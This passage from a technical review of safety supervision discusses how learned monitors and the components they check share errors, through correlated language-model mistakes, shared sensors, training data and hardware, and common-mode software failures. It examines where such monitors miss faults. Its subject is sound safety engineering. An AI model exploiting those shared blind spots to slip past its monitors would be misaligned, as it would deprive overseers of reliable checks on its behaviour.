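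The effect is still a good reason to test performer and supervisor together after each retraining. Popov and Strigini explain that a change to the performer is certain to help only if it fixes some failures and causes no new ones, and nobody can guarantee that when retraining a neural network. A laser scanner or a mechanical brake is easier to supervise in this respect, because its typical failures stay much the same until its manufacturer changes the design.

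### Learned models that make the same mistakes

If the supervisor is also a learned model, it may have learned the same mistakes as the component it supervises. Most of the recent measurements of shared mistakes concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

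A supervisor that works out its own answer and compares it with the performer's will miss an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the supervisor is also wrong on half of the questions that the performer gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the supervisor misses 30% of the performer's errors, compared with about 17% if they match only by chance. Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which one model graded the others. The grader gave less accurate models too much credit because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

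*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement among models that answered a question incorrectly, which chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

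Better models may not stop a supervisor and the component it supervises from failing together. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. It is uncertain how far this applies to pedestrian detectors, which learn from different kinds of data. The results for camera and lidar suggest that perception models also fail together, though less completely.

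### What performer and supervisor share

The designs in this table differ mainly in whether sharing a sensor, training data or hardware could cause both the supervisor and the component it supervises to fail. The last column gives an assumption that both depend on.

| Arrangement | Shared sensors | Shared training data | Shared hardware | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and learned monitor | The scanner's own measurements | None | None, if the monitor has its own computer and relay | The installer set up the protective field correctly |
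| Lift brake and vibration monitor | None | None | The sensor is glued to the brake | The shoes grip when the air gap is right |
| E-Gas levels 1 and 2 | Pedal sensors | None | Processor, which a separate chip checks | The specified torque is right |
| Toyota's fail-safes, as Barr describes them | Pedal signals through one input block | None | Task, processor and memory | Task X keeps running |
| Perception Simplex | Lidar, if the learned detector uses it | None | Brakes | The car can brake as hard as expected |
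| Synergistic Simplex | Camera and lidar | Lane and obstacle detection came from one model in the tests | Brakes | Lane errors rarely coincide with missed obstacles |
| SMIRK's detector and autoencoder | One camera image, and the radar that triggers both | The same three pedestrian figures | Not tested | Real pedestrians resemble the simulated ones |
| Runway detector and model-error monitor | One camera image | The same training images | Not tested | Rendered images resemble real ones |

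Training data becomes a shared weakness only when both the supervisor and the component it supervises are learned, as in SMIRK and the runway system. In those systems, both parts also receive the same image, and this kind of sharing is often deliberate. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), for example, the monitor takes the same inputs as the model it supervises and predicts how risky the model's output is. This lets the monitor assess the exact situation the model is in, but glare that hides a pedestrian from the model also hides the pedestrian from the monitor.

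Measured miss rates vary widely even among learned monitors, from at most 5% in the lift monitor's first test to about half for the three runway monitors together. The tests differ too much to support a ranking, but they show why a designer cannot infer the miss rate from a list of shared parts.

### Different sensors, data and teams

Running a second copy of the same software does not protect against a design fault. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) describe the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose two navigation units ran identical software and shut down for the same reason. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had already been used on more than 8.7 million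 flights with no similar failure reported.

Using separate teams helps, but less than it would if their programs failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. Ashmore and colleagues also cite a study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Programs in different languages failed in more varied ways, but combining programs helped less as the individual programs became more reliable. Students and hobby programmers wrote the programs in both studies, so the results may not carry over to aircraft software.

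AI-written programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises one study in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. This threefold reduction is useful, but much smaller than a designer who assumed independent failures would have expected. In another study, combining different models gave less than half the improvement that independence would predict.

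The evidence that different training data reduces shared errors is weaker. Companies train on overlapping public data, so a model from another company may not be the independent check that developers often assume. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other models in the larger of Kim and colleagues' two sets, and 2.2 points more often in the smaller. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training data, and none of the experiments described here involved training two pedestrian detectors on separate data and counting their shared misses.

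The evidence is better for using different sensors. Within 10 metres, Cao and colleagues' lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector had missed. The benefit depends on the cause of the failure, however. A lidar is a good supervisor for a camera at night but a poor one in fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog among the conditions that scatter light, which affects both cameras and lidar, and reports that bad weather affects radar much less.

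Possenti and colleagues have also published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. A tester could use it to degrade the data from several sensors at once and count how many of the performer's failures the supervisor still catches. So far, they have shown what the degraded data looks like but not how detectors or monitors respond to it.

A supervisor can also check a different property. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier than a low level in the engines' tanks. In an older experiment that Ashmore and colleagues cite, a naval command system checked the results of its program and ran an alternative if a check failed. This dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, a useful gain that still leaves a miss rate of 26%.

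The most direct way to test a supervisor is to run it on real failures of the current version of the model it supervises. Those failures take longer to collect as the model improves, and testers have to collect new ones after each retraining because the old failures came from a different version.
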